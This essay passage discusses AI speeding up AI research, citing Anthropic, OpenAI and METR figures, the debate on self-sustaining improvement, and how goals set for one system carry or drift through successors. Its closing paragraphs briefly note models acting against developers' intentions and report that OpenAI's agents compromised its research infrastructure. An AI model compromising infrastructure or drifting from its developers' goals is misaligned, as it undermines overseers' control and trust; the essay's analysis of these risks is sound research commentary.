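With *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 8, the result is about 1.8. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The limit it describes already affects Anthropic, where people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, started instead from the quantity of code. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good as it used to be, eight times as much of it implies that researchers' effective output has more than doubled. Some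 of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Measures of whole tasks are more useful. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, a Chinese news article on figures that Anthropic released, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

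OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents at the company did 3.1 working days of work for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported newer OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

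These companies are measuring themselves, and they have products to sell. METR, an outside organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

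### Whether the improvement can feed itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results might speed it up further. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that this could compress years of progress into months or less. One of them, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, had written in May in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that there was a 60% or greater chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

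The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model, which isn't Naam's own, gives a sense of what this means. Suppose each unit of progress enables AI to contribute another *r* units. The total is then

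1 + *r* + *r*² + ... = 1/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

At *r* = 1, the process would keep going by itself. If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the original gain.

Naam argues that progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and he saw no signs of acceleration in September. METR's estimate counts against his second claim, at least for one company. It doesn't refute his main argument, because a laboratory can work twice as fast even if each improvement takes more work than the last. Naam also says he could be wrong and the data are poor. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect obstacles to slow such growth eventually, and say nobody knows when.

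The dispute is about speed. Even if Naam is right, machines could still make better design choices than people do.

### Who decides what counts as better

A system can improve a design only if it has a way to tell which designs are better. This is easy when a program can measure the result. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. As with computer-checked proofs, the people who set the test don't need to know how to make the code faster themselves.

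Scores like this depend on someone having stated the problem. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study of weak-to-strong training designed all their own experiments, but Anthropic notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Sankaralingam (2026) argues in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* that stating the right problem is the scarce skill in chip design. His system was given problem descriptions from published papers, with the solutions removed. It produced a workable design in 95% of 165 runs and exactly rediscovered the published solution in 32%. The models may have been trained on some of those papers. A carefully stated problem also contains many hints, by Gowers's measure of difficulty.

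People are not especially good at finding the right problem either. Sankaralingam's example is chips that run language models. Reading a prompt mostly takes calculation, while writing the reply mostly takes access to memory, so using different chips for the two stages could handle 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work. He thinks simple analysis could have revealed this years earlier, but chip companies kept making one kind of chip for both. His system tries to find such problems itself, for example by predicting the next bottleneck after each fix.

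Anthropic has some evidence about choices that are harder to score. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Because the judge was also an AI system, these results depend on how well it can recognize a better step.

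This experiment shows that an AI system can supply its own judge, but someone then has to decide whether to trust that judge. Oh and colleagues' learning rule sets the targets that each agent learns from. In effect, a machine wrote the agents' immediate objective, and people wrote only the outer objective of scoring well in the games.

The judgements that take longest to check are the hardest to hand over to AI systems. A system can run 1,440 one-minute tests in a day, but if it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, the system gets only two results a year, the same as a person. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. People may be better at these tasks for now, or companies may want to keep control regardless of who is better.

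### Whether an early goal still limits the result

Suppose people set a goal for one system, measured by a score, and that system designs a second, which designs a third, and so on. If each system selects its successor by the original score, the last one will still be optimised for that score, with the same omissions. The gap between the score and what people wanted may even grow, as it does when a system over-optimises a proxy. But the original goal doesn't limit how capable later systems become at pursuing it.

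Other early choices can limit capability. Oh and colleagues found that the rule worked better on new tasks when it was discovered on a larger and more varied set. The people who picked the first 57 games had therefore limited a rule that they did not write. People or machines can loosen such a limit by choosing better tasks.

A goal can also change if each system sets the next one's objective according to its own understanding of that goal. If each system passed on the goal correctly 99% of the time, and nothing corrected mistakes, the goal would survive 50 generations only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Natural selection is a loose precedent, since it favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, yet many of their descendants use contraception.

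Anthropic considers it possible that the rare cases in which today's models act against their developers' intentions could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. It also considers it possible that later models might be good enough at alignment research to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop. Goals that drifted from one model to the next would count against the claim that people supply all of a machine's aims.

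No experiment has followed a goal through many generations of systems without people stepping in. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and changed their training conditions.
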